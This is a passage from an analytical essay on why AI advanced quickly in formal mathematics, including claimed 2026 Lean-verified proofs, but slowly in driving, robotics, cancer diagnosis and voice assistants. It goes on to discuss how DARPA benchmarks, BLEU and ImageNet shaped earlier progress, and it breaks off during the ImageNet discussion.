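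OpenAI's researchers helped the agents by carrying key ideas from one team of agents to another, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). The article describes the problem as having no clear practical value.

The Riemann hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from its expected value. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as Lean code with a four-page note but no paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical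 setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The code runs to 17 million lines, far too many for a person to referee. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) nevertheless certified the proof one day later, after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main public library of mathematics.
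- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement and not a subtly easier one.
- Several separately written programs checked every step of the logic. They worked on an exported copy, so that malicious code hidden in the original couldn't interfere.

Two of those programs come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled and that one independent checker processed the whole export in under 28 minutes.

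### Why mathematics is easy to train

The simplest check compares the model's final answer with an answer key. If a problem asks how many solutions an equation has and the answer is 204, a program rewards the model for answering 204. This takes almost no computation, but someone has to know the answer beforehand, and a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning or a lucky guess.

Lean removes both weaknesses. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author writes the claim in Lean, then the argument: one number is 2m, the other is 2n, and their sum is 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the definitions and the permitted rules, and it rejects the proof if a step is missing. A developer can use that verdict as the reward in training. The kernel needs only the statement and the attempted proof, so even an unsolved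 problem can serve as a training task if someone has stated it correctly. Few fields have a comparable check. A lawyer, for example, can't state the purpose of a new indemnity clause precisely enough for a program to tell whether the clause achieves it.

Most mathematics problems also don't require developers to build and debug a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an office program. Barber and Denain note that the model usually has no tools to operate, so a task can be little more than a question with a checkable answer.

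Textbooks, contests and centuries of research supply mathematical questions for AI models. Some collections are now written in a form that lets software check the answers. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026 and all stated in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A model must prove or disprove each problem within a fixed budget.

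Formal proofs, however, were scarce. In TWIML AI's *Building an AI Mathematician with Carina Hong* (2025), Axiom's founder discusses the massive gap between the amount of ordinary code and formal mathematical code, and the difficulty of translating prose proofs into Lean. Formal mathematics advanced despite this shortage, which counts against the theory that coding advanced because of its enormous public archive. A good way to check proofs may partly make up for a lack of examples. The theory's defenders can reply that models learned to write Lean largely by learning to write other code.

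### Why companies invested in proofs they couldn't sell

AI companies had several reasons of their own to invest in mathematics despite low commercial demand. One was its use as a measure of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement puts the model's Tier 4 mathematics score near the top, ahead of form-filling and updating customer records. Most buyers will never need a research-level proof, but they may take the score as a sign that the model is generally intelligent.

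Mathematics may therefore earn some revenue indirectly, which slightly weakens the case against commercial demand as an explanation. The argument is weak, though, because any impressive feat, including chess, could help sell a general model. This kind of demand can't explain why companies chose mathematics over other feats.

The Information reported, before Axiom had a product, that some developers at OpenAI and other companies also believed a model that learns hard mathematics can apply similar reasoning to other problems. If they were right, commercial demand for solving those problems gave companies a reason to train models on mathematics.

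Prestige clearly mattered in the Navier–Stokes case, and a customer's order played no part. According to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI heard rumours on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been resolved. It then set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones. The rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had spent almost a year on related questions. Willison thinks OpenAI saw an opportunity to show off its newest model.

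The companies also employ people who care about these problems. Quanta Magazine describes the OpenAI team as mathematicians, and Alpöge had been interested in the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. Such staff can write problems and recognise promising ideas without outside help, as the companies' programmers can with code. A company's goals may therefore depend partly on its employees' backgrounds.

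### What the work cost

No AI company publishes its budget for mathematics, but a few sums are public:

| Item | Amount | Main weakness as a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic, total raised by November 2025 | $295 million | Money raised, not yet all spent |
| Axiom, two rounds, 2025 and 2026 | $264 million | Raised partly to verify software |
| OpenAI's September 2026 attempt on several open problems | About $15 million | Customer prices, output only |

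Axiom's total combines the $64 million that Sacra records for October 2025 with the $200 million reported in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). On the second round, SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) describes a plan to guarantee that AI-written programs are secure and accurate. Sacra mentions quantitative finance as another hoped-for market. Harmonic similarly presents formal proof as a way to prevent wrong answers in general. So some expected commercial demand was behind the start-ups' funding, but it was for reliable software and reasoning, not for mathematics itself.

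Willison calculated the $15 million figure by applying GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens to the roughly 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems they tried. The Navier–Stokes work used 130 billion of those tokens, which would cost about $6.5 million at that price, more than six times the $1 million prize. The actual costs could be well above or below these estimates, because OpenAI used an unreleased model, customer prices normally include a margin, and the calculation leaves out everything the agents read.

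Training the model cost far more than this one attempt, but only an unknown part of that training concerned mathematics. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. A 1% share for mathematics would be $190 million, and a 5% share would be $950 million. Since several companies are pursuing the same goal, total investment of hundreds of millions of dollars a year seems likely, and more than a billion is possible. These totals are guesses, because nobody outside the companies knows the actual shares.

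Developers therefore invested in mathematics too, though it probably cost them much less than coding because it needs fewer environments and has no product to support. If mathematics received a tenth of coding's investment and improved equally fast, it would have to be about 3.2 times as trainable as coding, with β at 0.5 as in the earlier example. The one-tenth figure is invented, but mathematics is plausibly the more trainable of the two.

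Harmonic offers some evidence that mathematics is highly trainable. It reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad on no more than $175 million, since the other $120 million it has raised came afterwards, in November 2025. OpenAI and Google, which reached the same level that summer, have much larger budgets. But Harmonic may have saved a great deal of money by building on methods and models that larger companies had already paid to develop.

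Mathematics brought in hardly any revenue while AI was improving at it, so revenue is unlikely to have caused the progress. Investment is harder to rule out as a cause. The demand account can explain the progress quite well if it leaves out customers and keeps only developers' priorities.

### Smaller purchases and larger results

The year 2026 may have provided a rough natural experiment. If AI companies cut their spending on mathematics and nothing else changed, slower progress would suggest that the spending had mattered. Around the start of the year, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that "math might be shrinking" as a category of training tasks. The near-perfect Tier 4 score and both Millennium proofs came eight to eleven months later.

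Investment may still have made a difference. One person's impression is weak evidence for a decline, and even a real decline would probably have slowed progress too little to notice. If outside purchases were 5% of all investment in mathematics and companies halved them, total investment would fall by 2.5%. With β at 0.5, progress would slow by little more than 1%.

The companies may also have moved the work in-house, as they had been doing with other training tasks. Mathematics is one of the easiest fields to bring in-house, since the companies employ mathematicians and the tasks don't require copies of software. If they did, purchases could have fallen while investment rose. Records of how many mathematics tasks each company trained on would settle this, but they are private.

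Coding budgets may also have paid for part of the progress in mathematics. Hong credits better code generation, along with reasoning models and Lean, for making an AI mathematician possible. A proof in Lean is a program, and one with 175,187 files is more like a giant software project than a journal article. The MiMo developers also report mathematical gains from coding practice.

Coding skill doesn't fully explain mathematical ability, however. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an Epoch AI index that scores each field separately. Astra set the record in mathematics with 170, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If mathematical ability simply followed coding ability, Fable should have led in both. OpenAI may have invested relatively more in mathematics and Anthropic in code, which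 would be evidence that priorities matter, but neither company has disclosed how it divided its investment.

The dates would also fit a delay between buying tasks and seeing results. A company that bought tasks in 2025 could have used them in several training runs and released the resulting models in 2026. If so, any cut in purchases in early 2026 would start to hurt results only later, perhaps in 2027, and the autumn results are too early to show it.

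The remaining explanation is that models had become so easy to train in mathematics that companies no longer needed to buy many tasks. A model that can already write proofs can practise on new statements, with Lean checking the proofs, and the company pays only for computing. This probably contributed, though it is hard to distinguish from in-house work, because a company that generates its own problems is working in-house.

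The Millennium proofs also depended on spending that had little to do with training tasks. OpenAI ran thousands of agents for days on problems it had chosen. If it had given the same model only a few dollars' worth of computing, the Navier–Stokes problem might still be open. Part of the jump from contest problems to famous conjectures therefore came from companies' willingness to spend millions on a single answer. The Tier 4 score is better evidence that the models themselves improved.

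The most likely explanations for the fast progress in mathematics are in-house work and the subject's high trainability, and coding probably contributed somewhat. The reported decline in purchases is consistent with all three, so it can't show that investment was unimportant.

### Whether mathematics improves other skills

If training in mathematics improves a model's legal or managerial work, companies could rationally spend heavily on it even though nobody buys proofs. The idea has some support. OpenAI's o1, the model that began the current wave of reinforcement learning, trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. In his 2025 review, which Barber and Denain quote, Karpathy observes that models trained on many checkable tasks develop strategies that look like reasoning to people. Strategies such as splitting a problem into parts and rechecking a doubtful step should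 help with a tax question as well as a proof.

But that training mixed mathematics with other tasks, so the effect of mathematics alone is unknown. Measuring it would require comparing otherwise identical models trained on different fields, and no AI company seems to have published such a comparison for a leading model. Still, the developers' belief that mathematical training improves other abilities explains why they invested in it.

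The evidence against broad transfer is also indirect. A founder whose company builds training environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other capabilities. The founder has a financial interest in this view, because elaborate environments earn such a company more than mathematics tasks do. The remark still fits what happened to purchases, since a company that had found strong transfer would have had good reason to keep buying the cheapest tasks available.

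The models' uneven abilities are more persuasive evidence against broad transfer from mathematics. By autumn 2026, AI could help to prove conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but when models designed AI tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Astra also led in mathematics but not in software engineering, even though both fields depend on careful logical work. Some skill may still transfer, since the models might have done even worse at these tasks without the mathematics training. But the results rule out the strongest version of the claim, that a model that masters mathematics will soon master everything that requires thought.

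Transfer to software is the most plausible, and Axiom's business depends on it. A guarantee that a program never reads memory it shouldn't is a theorem about that program, and a model that proves theorems in Lean can try to prove it directly. Lean was originally meant for such work. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). But software, like mathematics, can be checked easily and reliably, so success there would give investors in mathematics a product to sell without showing that work on proofs makes a model better at tasks that only people can judge.

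## Fields with high demand and heavy spending where progress came slowly

AI advanced quickly in mathematics although few customers were paying for it, but slowly in driving, where the value of a working product was obvious. Investors put tens of billions of dollars into self-driving cars years before ChatGPT, yet people in most cities still can't order a ride in one. Robots, cancer diagnosis and voice assistants also attracted heavy spending and disappointed for years. Money and demand were not enough to make these fields among the first to succeed.

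### Self-driving cars

Google's self-driving project, now the company Waymo, began in January 2009, according to The Conversation. In 2012 Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be using self-driving cars within about five years. The Week's *Tech leaders promised we'd be riding in driverless vehicles by now* reports that Elon Musk called autonomous driving basically a solved problem in 2016. Brookings, an American research institute, thought investment in self-driving cars was the leading edge of AI development. It quoted Qi Lu, then a senior executive at the Chinese company Baidu, who expected the car to be the first major commercial application of autonomous systems.

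Estimates of spending on self-driving cars depend on what they count. *Will $80 Billion Investment in Self-Driving Cars Be a Waste?* (McIntyre, 2018) reports the Brookings total as over $80 billion from 2014 onwards, including chips, sensors, digital maps and ride-hailing apps. The Week gives $100 billion for 2010 to 2021. McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* puts disclosed investment in autonomous driving at $231 billion between 2010 and mid-2025. That averages about $15 billion a year, roughly 15 times what Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019.

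Much of the money spent on self-driving cars produced no lasting service. Ford wrote down $2.7 billion on its venture Argo AI, and according to Arpu, General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise before giving up on robotaxis in 2024.

Waymo did succeed, at least on city streets. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that it provides more than half a million rides a week. In 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure is corrected upward because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag inflates were also 82% less common, and Waymo's analysis doesn't apply the correction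 to them, so the result doesn't depend on it.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo had trouble in November 2026. Three of its cars entered a construction closure near San Francisco, and separately a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and the company then paused freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything. But it had paused freeway rides once before in 2026 after similar incidents, and the changes it made then didn't solve the problem. *Driverless continues driving nowhere* (2022) quoted a list of unsolved difficulties from Bloomberg that included construction and traffic cones.

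Rare events are a large part of the reason for the delay. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in its areas have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury per million miles, or one in nearly five million miles. The chance that an equally safe car would drive m million miles without one is:

e^(−0.21 × m)

This falls below 5% only at about 14 million miles. A company whose car has never seriously hurt anyone must therefore drive that far to be 95% confident that the car is safer than people in this respect. Major software changes make the old miles less informative. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, raises this point against the 82% figure in Sataua's article, because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles.

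Driving also shows that a skill can be hard to train even when failures are easy to recognize. Anyone can see that a car has driven into a construction site, but the car can't repeat that mistake a thousand times in an afternoon to learn from it, as a coding model can with a failing test. Simulators help, but engineers can only simulate a strange situation after they have thought of it or a real car has encountered it.

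By METR's doubling times, Tesla's system improved about a fifth as fast as software, which gives a rough idea of how much harder driving is to train. If both fields had received equal investment, driving would be a fifth as trainable as software. If driving had received four times as much, it would be a tenth as trainable, assuming β is 0.5. These ratios are only illustrative because METR used a different method for cars.

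### Robots

Factories have used robots since the 1960s, but mostly to repeat fixed movements. Robots that can handle unfamiliar objects are much newer, and there is no good total for what companies have spent on them. Apptronik, which makes the humanoid robot Apollo, has raised $935 million, according to *Apollo at Mercedes-Benz*, a page from the vendor iFactory.

In the best-known factory trial of 2026, Apollo robots running Google DeepMind's models picked up loose metal brackets at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany and sorted them into containers. They succeeded 96% of the time, but the project is still a proof of concept, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). A production line needs a higher success rate. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket and errors are independent, the robots would get all ten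 brackets in a kit right only 66% of the time.

The new model improved greatly on some tasks. Its success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

General language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried ten new scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any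 laundry in the washing machine.

Laundry is hard for robots because cloth changes shape whenever they touch it, and a camera can't show how firmly a hand is gripping. Robots also get little practice. In a test by the robotics company XDOF, six workstations together complete 480 real trials a day, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). A coding model that attempts each of 10,000 tasks 64 times makes 640,000 attempts in one training run. XDOF's workstations would need more than three and a half years to complete that many trials.

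Robots also learn far less efficiently than humans, who adjust after one or two mistakes, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, told The Next Web (*Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*).

### Cancer diagnosis and Watson Health

IBM's computer Watson beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and IBM soon presented it as a future adviser to doctors. MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas, spent $62 million on a Watson project that ended without a product in clinical use. IBM spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies, including $1 billion for Merge Healthcare, which was supposed to help Watson read medical images. IBM sold most of the health business in 2022, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

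Watson Health failed mainly because the product wasn't good enough. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations. Doctors had trained the cancer adviser on a small number of invented patients instead of a large collection of real cases. Real records were scattered among hospitals, full of abbreviations, and often missing the patient's outcome. General language models now do some of what IBM promised, but they were trained on far more text than Watson's trainers could write.

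Reading medical scans looked more promising, because hospitals store millions of images and a later biopsy can show whether a suspicious spot was cancer. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training radiologists, since AI would do better within five years. Ten years later, radiologists still read scans, though there is now good evidence that AI helps them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, The Lancet) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and it also marked suspicious areas. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% when two radiologists worked without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5%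 of healthy women.

In these percentages, a missed cancer is one found between screenings or within two years. Such cancers fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The percentages imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. So most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a little from fewer turning up later. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have caused no harm for years. Longer follow-up would show how much the women benefited.

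The trial also shows how long medical evidence takes to arrive. Researchers enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, waited for missed cancers to appear, and published this result in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0, a specialised product. Its ability therefore predates the publication by about five years.

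### Voice assistants

Amazon released its voice assistant, Alexa, in 2014. The division that makes Alexa, Kindles and other devices lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024. Research accounted for only part of the loss, because Amazon also sold Alexa speakers cheaply and expected to earn money later.

Alexa already recognised speech well. It sorted each transcribed request into a category, such as setting a timer, picked out details such as "ten minutes", and ran code that programmers had written for that category. Every new ability required more programming, and a request that fitted no category usually failed. Adding thousands of abilities didn't give Alexa a general understanding of language.

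In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on language models. By then, chatbots could already hold spoken conversations about almost anything. Voice assistants are therefore the clearest case of a field where companies spent heavily on one method and then made quick progress with another.

Voice assistants are a less clear case of high commercial demand. People bought smart speakers in huge numbers, but used them mainly for music, timers and the weather, and paid little for the assistant itself. Amazon seems to have invested in the hope that customers would shop by voice, but they mostly didn't.

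### Slow capability and slow adoption

Capability is what a system can do when someone lets it try, and adoption is how many people let it. Different obstacles can slow each of them:

| Case | Main obstacles to capability | Main obstacles to adoption |
|---|---|---|
| City driving | Rare events, dangerous trials | Permits, liability, building a fleet |
| Freeway driving | Construction zones, police stops | California's ban |
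| Household robots | Touch, soft objects, slow practice | High cost and low speed |
| Breast screening | Small number of cancers among many scans | Years of follow-up in trials |
| Watson for cancer | Scarce and messy patient data | Doctors' distrust of its advice |
| Early voice assistants | Abilities that programmers wrote one by one | Few |

Driverless cars in cities are now held back more by limited adoption than by limited capability. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, and all of Waymo's driverless miles to date equal less than 0.01% of that. The technology looks much weaker when judged by rides alone than by its crash record. Early voice assistants, by contrast, were in millions of kitchens before they could do much.

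Rules can't explain the robots' failure to load a dishwasher, because the robots were simulated and faced no permit requirements or lawsuits. Rules also don't fully explain the freeway pause, since California acted after the cars had made mistakes. But slow adoption can slow capability, because a company learns less about roads its cars don't drive on. Waymo has limited this loss by continuing to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

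### Whether the methods were ready

A supporter of the demand account can reply that the early money went to methods that weren't ready, and that progress came quickly once general models arrived. Robotics supports this. *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) describes a version of Google DeepMind's general Gemini model for robots, introduced in March 2025. In XDOF's test of 16 real tasks, the success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months of autumn 2026. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

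Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests. Playground's business is evaluating robots, so it benefits from excitement about them, but its numbers are detailed. The best system's odds of outscoring a fixed older system rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. Most of the increase came from Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, while models built only for robots stayed on the slower trend. Even so, the best language model completes only about one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115.

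But to reply that a method wasn't ready is to concede that the field had low trainability at the time. The money that later made robots more trainable went largely into text and code, and AI companies didn't spend it to meet household demand for help with laundry. General models therefore show that investment matters, but it didn't have to follow demand in the field that benefited.

The reply also doesn't fit every case. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and the mammography software was a specialised product from the same period. Both fields made progress, though slowly, without a general language model.

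As with trainability, researchers have to define readiness before they see the progress, or the reply can explain any result. They could define it as the date when a general model first succeeds at a small share of a field's tasks, say 3%, about the level at which several of Barber and Denain's interviewees would start training. If the demand account is right, fields with more demand should attract more investment and improve faster in the two or three years after they reach this level. If high-demand fields attracted more investment but didn't improve faster, the reply would fail.

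The evidence so far is mixed. The models mastered playing a toy piano, which nobody pays a robot to do, but failed at doing laundry, which many households would pay for. This suggests that demand still has little influence compared with the difficulty of the task, but it isn't a proper test because it compares levels of ability rather than improvement from an equal start.

Comparing companies gives more support to the idea that investment drives progress. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's models rose from the 79th to the 86th percentile on Playground's coding measure. Their robot rating rose by 317 points, which multiplies the odds of beating a given rival by about six. Google's models improved more in coding between two versions of Gemini 4, from the 64th to the 84th percentile, but their robot rating rose by only 70 points, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Better coding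 alone can't explain that difference. Playground believes that companies have started to train their models specifically for robots, though it says its public results can't establish the cause.

If Playground is right, targeted investment produced a large gain within months of the methods becoming ready. The first jump may have been more of an accident. In September 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as good at using computers, including for 3D design. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how the model's spatial reasoning made people wonder whether it could control robots, and how an OpenAI employee then had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. OpenAI could settle the matter by disclosing how much robot training each version received.

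### Why the disappointments are easy to remember

People remember self-driving cars and Watson partly because the promises about them were so public. High-demand fields where spending worked are less memorable. Companies spent heavily on web search, machine translation and credit-card fraud detection, and all three worked well enough that nobody cites them as puzzles. Fields with little demand and little progress leave even less of a record because hardly anyone works in them.

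Suppose that AI advances quickly in 15 of 20 high-demand fields and 5 of 20 low-demand fields. Quick progress is then three times as likely in high-demand fields. Someone who studies only the five high-demand fields where progress is slow can't see this difference, and may conclude that demand doesn't matter.

Disappointments chosen in this way can still refute the claim that enough money will advance any field on a schedule, because one clear failure is enough, but they can't show how often heavy spending fails to produce progress. Driving is stronger evidence than the others because Brookings and Qi Lu singled it out before the outcome was known. An observer in 2017 using investment to predict AI's first big success would probably have chosen self-driving cars over coding.

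### A list drawn up in advance

A fairer test would select fields by market size, regardless of news coverage. Researchers could rank activities by what people paid for them in 2015, then take the 30 largest and a random 30 from the rest. Market size should include unpaid time, valued at a reasonable wage, because people do most of their driving and laundry themselves. The list would probably include driving, cleaning and software, but also nursing and retail sales, which rarely come up in arguments about failed AI.

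For each activity, raters would use documents from 2015 to judge how much data existed, how long an attempt took, how dangerous a failure was and how easily someone could check the result. They would have to ignore later progress, which is difficult for people who have lived through it. Other researchers would record spending, and measure capability and adoption separately after five and ten years. Large fields that attracted little investment, as nursing may have done, would need a separate group because slow progress there can't show that spending fails.

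Hindsight could still influence which activities the researchers group together and what threshold they set for success. They could largely avoid this by publishing a second list now, with the ratings and measures fixed, and checking it in 2031. The list should include laundry robots, which have a huge potential market, growing investment and, as of November 2026, almost no success.

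## Funding and datasets before large language models

A test that ends in 2031 is slow, but funding for some fields already rose, stopped and started again in the decades before language models. In speech recognition, translation and image recognition, it is often possible to trace who paid, what the money bought and how quickly errors fell.

### The report that stopped machine translation

American defence and intelligence agencies funded research on translating Russian by computer for about ten years. In 1964 a committee known as ALPAC, led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, began to review the results. In its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee recognised two grounds for support, intellectual interest and a clear promise of practical benefit. It judged translation by its practical benefit and found no shortage of human translators. About 500 were looking for work through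 the government's employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

Machine translation wasn't saving time either. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that the Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because of the correction and production work that followed, while outside contractors took at least 65. The committee estimated that the government had spent $20 million, though Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer, because some of the money went on computer equipment. Most federal funding for machine translation then disappeared for about twenty years. The National Science Foundation did not take up the subject again until 1985, according to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*.

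The cut in translation research funding that ALPAC recommended is a poor test of whether funding affects progress. The committee recommended the cut because progress was slow, so slow progress afterwards doesn't show that the cut caused it. The cut was also gradual. Harvard's project ended in 1964, before the report, and the University of Texas project ran until 1975. Nobody could compare the quality of translations before and after, because no reliable measure existed. ALPAC had to set up its own experiment to judge quality, and the first item on its list of research to support was practical methods for evaluating translations.

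### A shared dataset, a score and a deadline

In a 1969 letter, Pierce made a similar complaint about speech recognition, writing that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and that nobody learned anything from them. Liberman (2010) recounts in *Fred Jelinek* that most American companies and universities then restricted themselves to very limited problems or left the field. IBM carried on from 1972 under Frederick Jelinek, partly because it hoped speech recognition would create demand for more computing power. Jelinek's group compared algorithms on the same recordings with a fixed, automatic score. In 1986 Charles Wayne of DARPA, the American defence research agency, made competing research groups do the same.

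In this arrangement, the funder pays people to record speech and transcribe it exactly. The organisers hold back some recordings for the test, and every team trains its software on the rest. On the test date, each team runs its software on the unseen recordings, and a program scores the results. The teams then meet, compare methods and prepare for the next round. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* set out the rules for an early round at the National Bureau of Standards, and DARPA held further rounds that October and in each of the next two years.

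The usual score is:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

If the speaker said "show all ships in the Indian Ocean today" and the software wrote "show old ships in Indian Ocean today", it got one word wrong and missed another. That is two errors in eight words, an error rate of 25%.

Telephone conversations were among the hardest speech to recognize, and DARPA paid for a collection of about 2,400 of them, called Switchboard. On conversations of this kind, IBM reported error rates of 43% in 1995, 15.2% in 2004, 8% in 2015 and 5.5% in 2017, the last of which was close to the rate for professional transcribers. The error rate fell by about 11% a year until 2004, but by only 6% a year over the next eleven years. DARPA had turned from English telephone calls to Arabic and Chinese around 2005, so the slowdown is consistent with its funding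 having mattered. But progress may instead have slowed because the older statistical methods had become harder to improve, and neural networks later brought the error rate down quickly again.

Liberman credits the arrangement with letting a great many small improvements accumulate, but also runs an organisation that distributes such datasets, so this isn't a neutral view. The steady fall in errors supports Liberman's claim, although no comparable field received the same money without the tests.

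### Paying for a way to check

A transcript serves as the answer key for a speech recognition test, and the funder has to buy it only once. If recording and transcribing a test takes 500 hours, and ten teams each score 100 versions of their software on it, the labour comes to half an hour per check, and every further check reduces the average. DARPA's money therefore paid for attempts at speech recognition and also reduced the labour needed to check the results.

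Translation was harder to score because a sentence has many good translations. In 2002 a team at IBM, working partly with DARPA money, published a score called BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a machine's translation shares with a human one. If the human wrote "the minister arrived in Cairo on Monday" and the machine wrote "the minister came to Cairo on Monday", five of the machine's seven words match, as do three of its six pairs of neighbouring words, so the machine loses marks for a good translation. But the average score over a whole test ranked systems in roughly the same order as human judges did, and it cost almost nothing to run.

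Defence funding blurs the line between two explanations of uneven progress, investment and trainability. Someone who rated fields in 2005 would probably have called translation fairly easy to check and credited its progress to trainability. But ALPAC had found no reliable measure in 1966, and defence money paid for part of the change. That money could be counted either as investment or as a cause of trainability. To separate the two explanations, ratings of verifiability have to date from before the funding, not just before the progress.

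Even with funding, progress is harder to measure in some fields than in others. People mostly agree on what a speaker said, so making an answer key for speech recognition takes only labour. Scoring translations automatically also required inventing a method, and the resulting scores were still cruder than those for speech.

Liberman thinks the most important advantage of the tests may have been that they proved gradual progress, which justified stable funding for decades before there was a very successful product. Demand from paying customers can't explain that funding. The approach also spread well beyond speech. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that DARPA had the authority and resources to make shared tests the norm in AI research, which helped move the field from hand-written rules to machine learning.

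### How ImageNet was built

Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began building ImageNet in 2007. Her team took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and collected candidate pictures for each from internet search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, then marked which pictures showed the thing named, such as a particular breed of dog. Several workers judged each picture, and the team kept those that enough of them agreed on. About 49,000 workers took part, and the collection grew to more than 14 million pictures.

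Fei-Fei Li has recalled that ImageNet won none of the federal grants she applied for. Team members had research grants from Google, Microsoft and other companies, and from the National Science Foundation. No total cost has been published, but an academic group could afford the project, so the cost was surely tiny compared with what investors later put into self-driving cars.

A yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. Software could make five guesses per picture, and an error meant that none of them was right. The best entries had these error rates:

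| Year | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 2.3% |

Karpathy, then a student of Li's, took the test himself and got about 5% wrong.

### Why image recognition improved in 2012

The winner in 2012 was AlexNet, a neural network with many layers (deep learning). Its three creators at the University of Toronto trained it for five to six days on two graphics processors made for video games. The runner-up had the same pictures but an error rate of 26.2%, worse than the previous year's winner, so the dataset alone wasn't enough.

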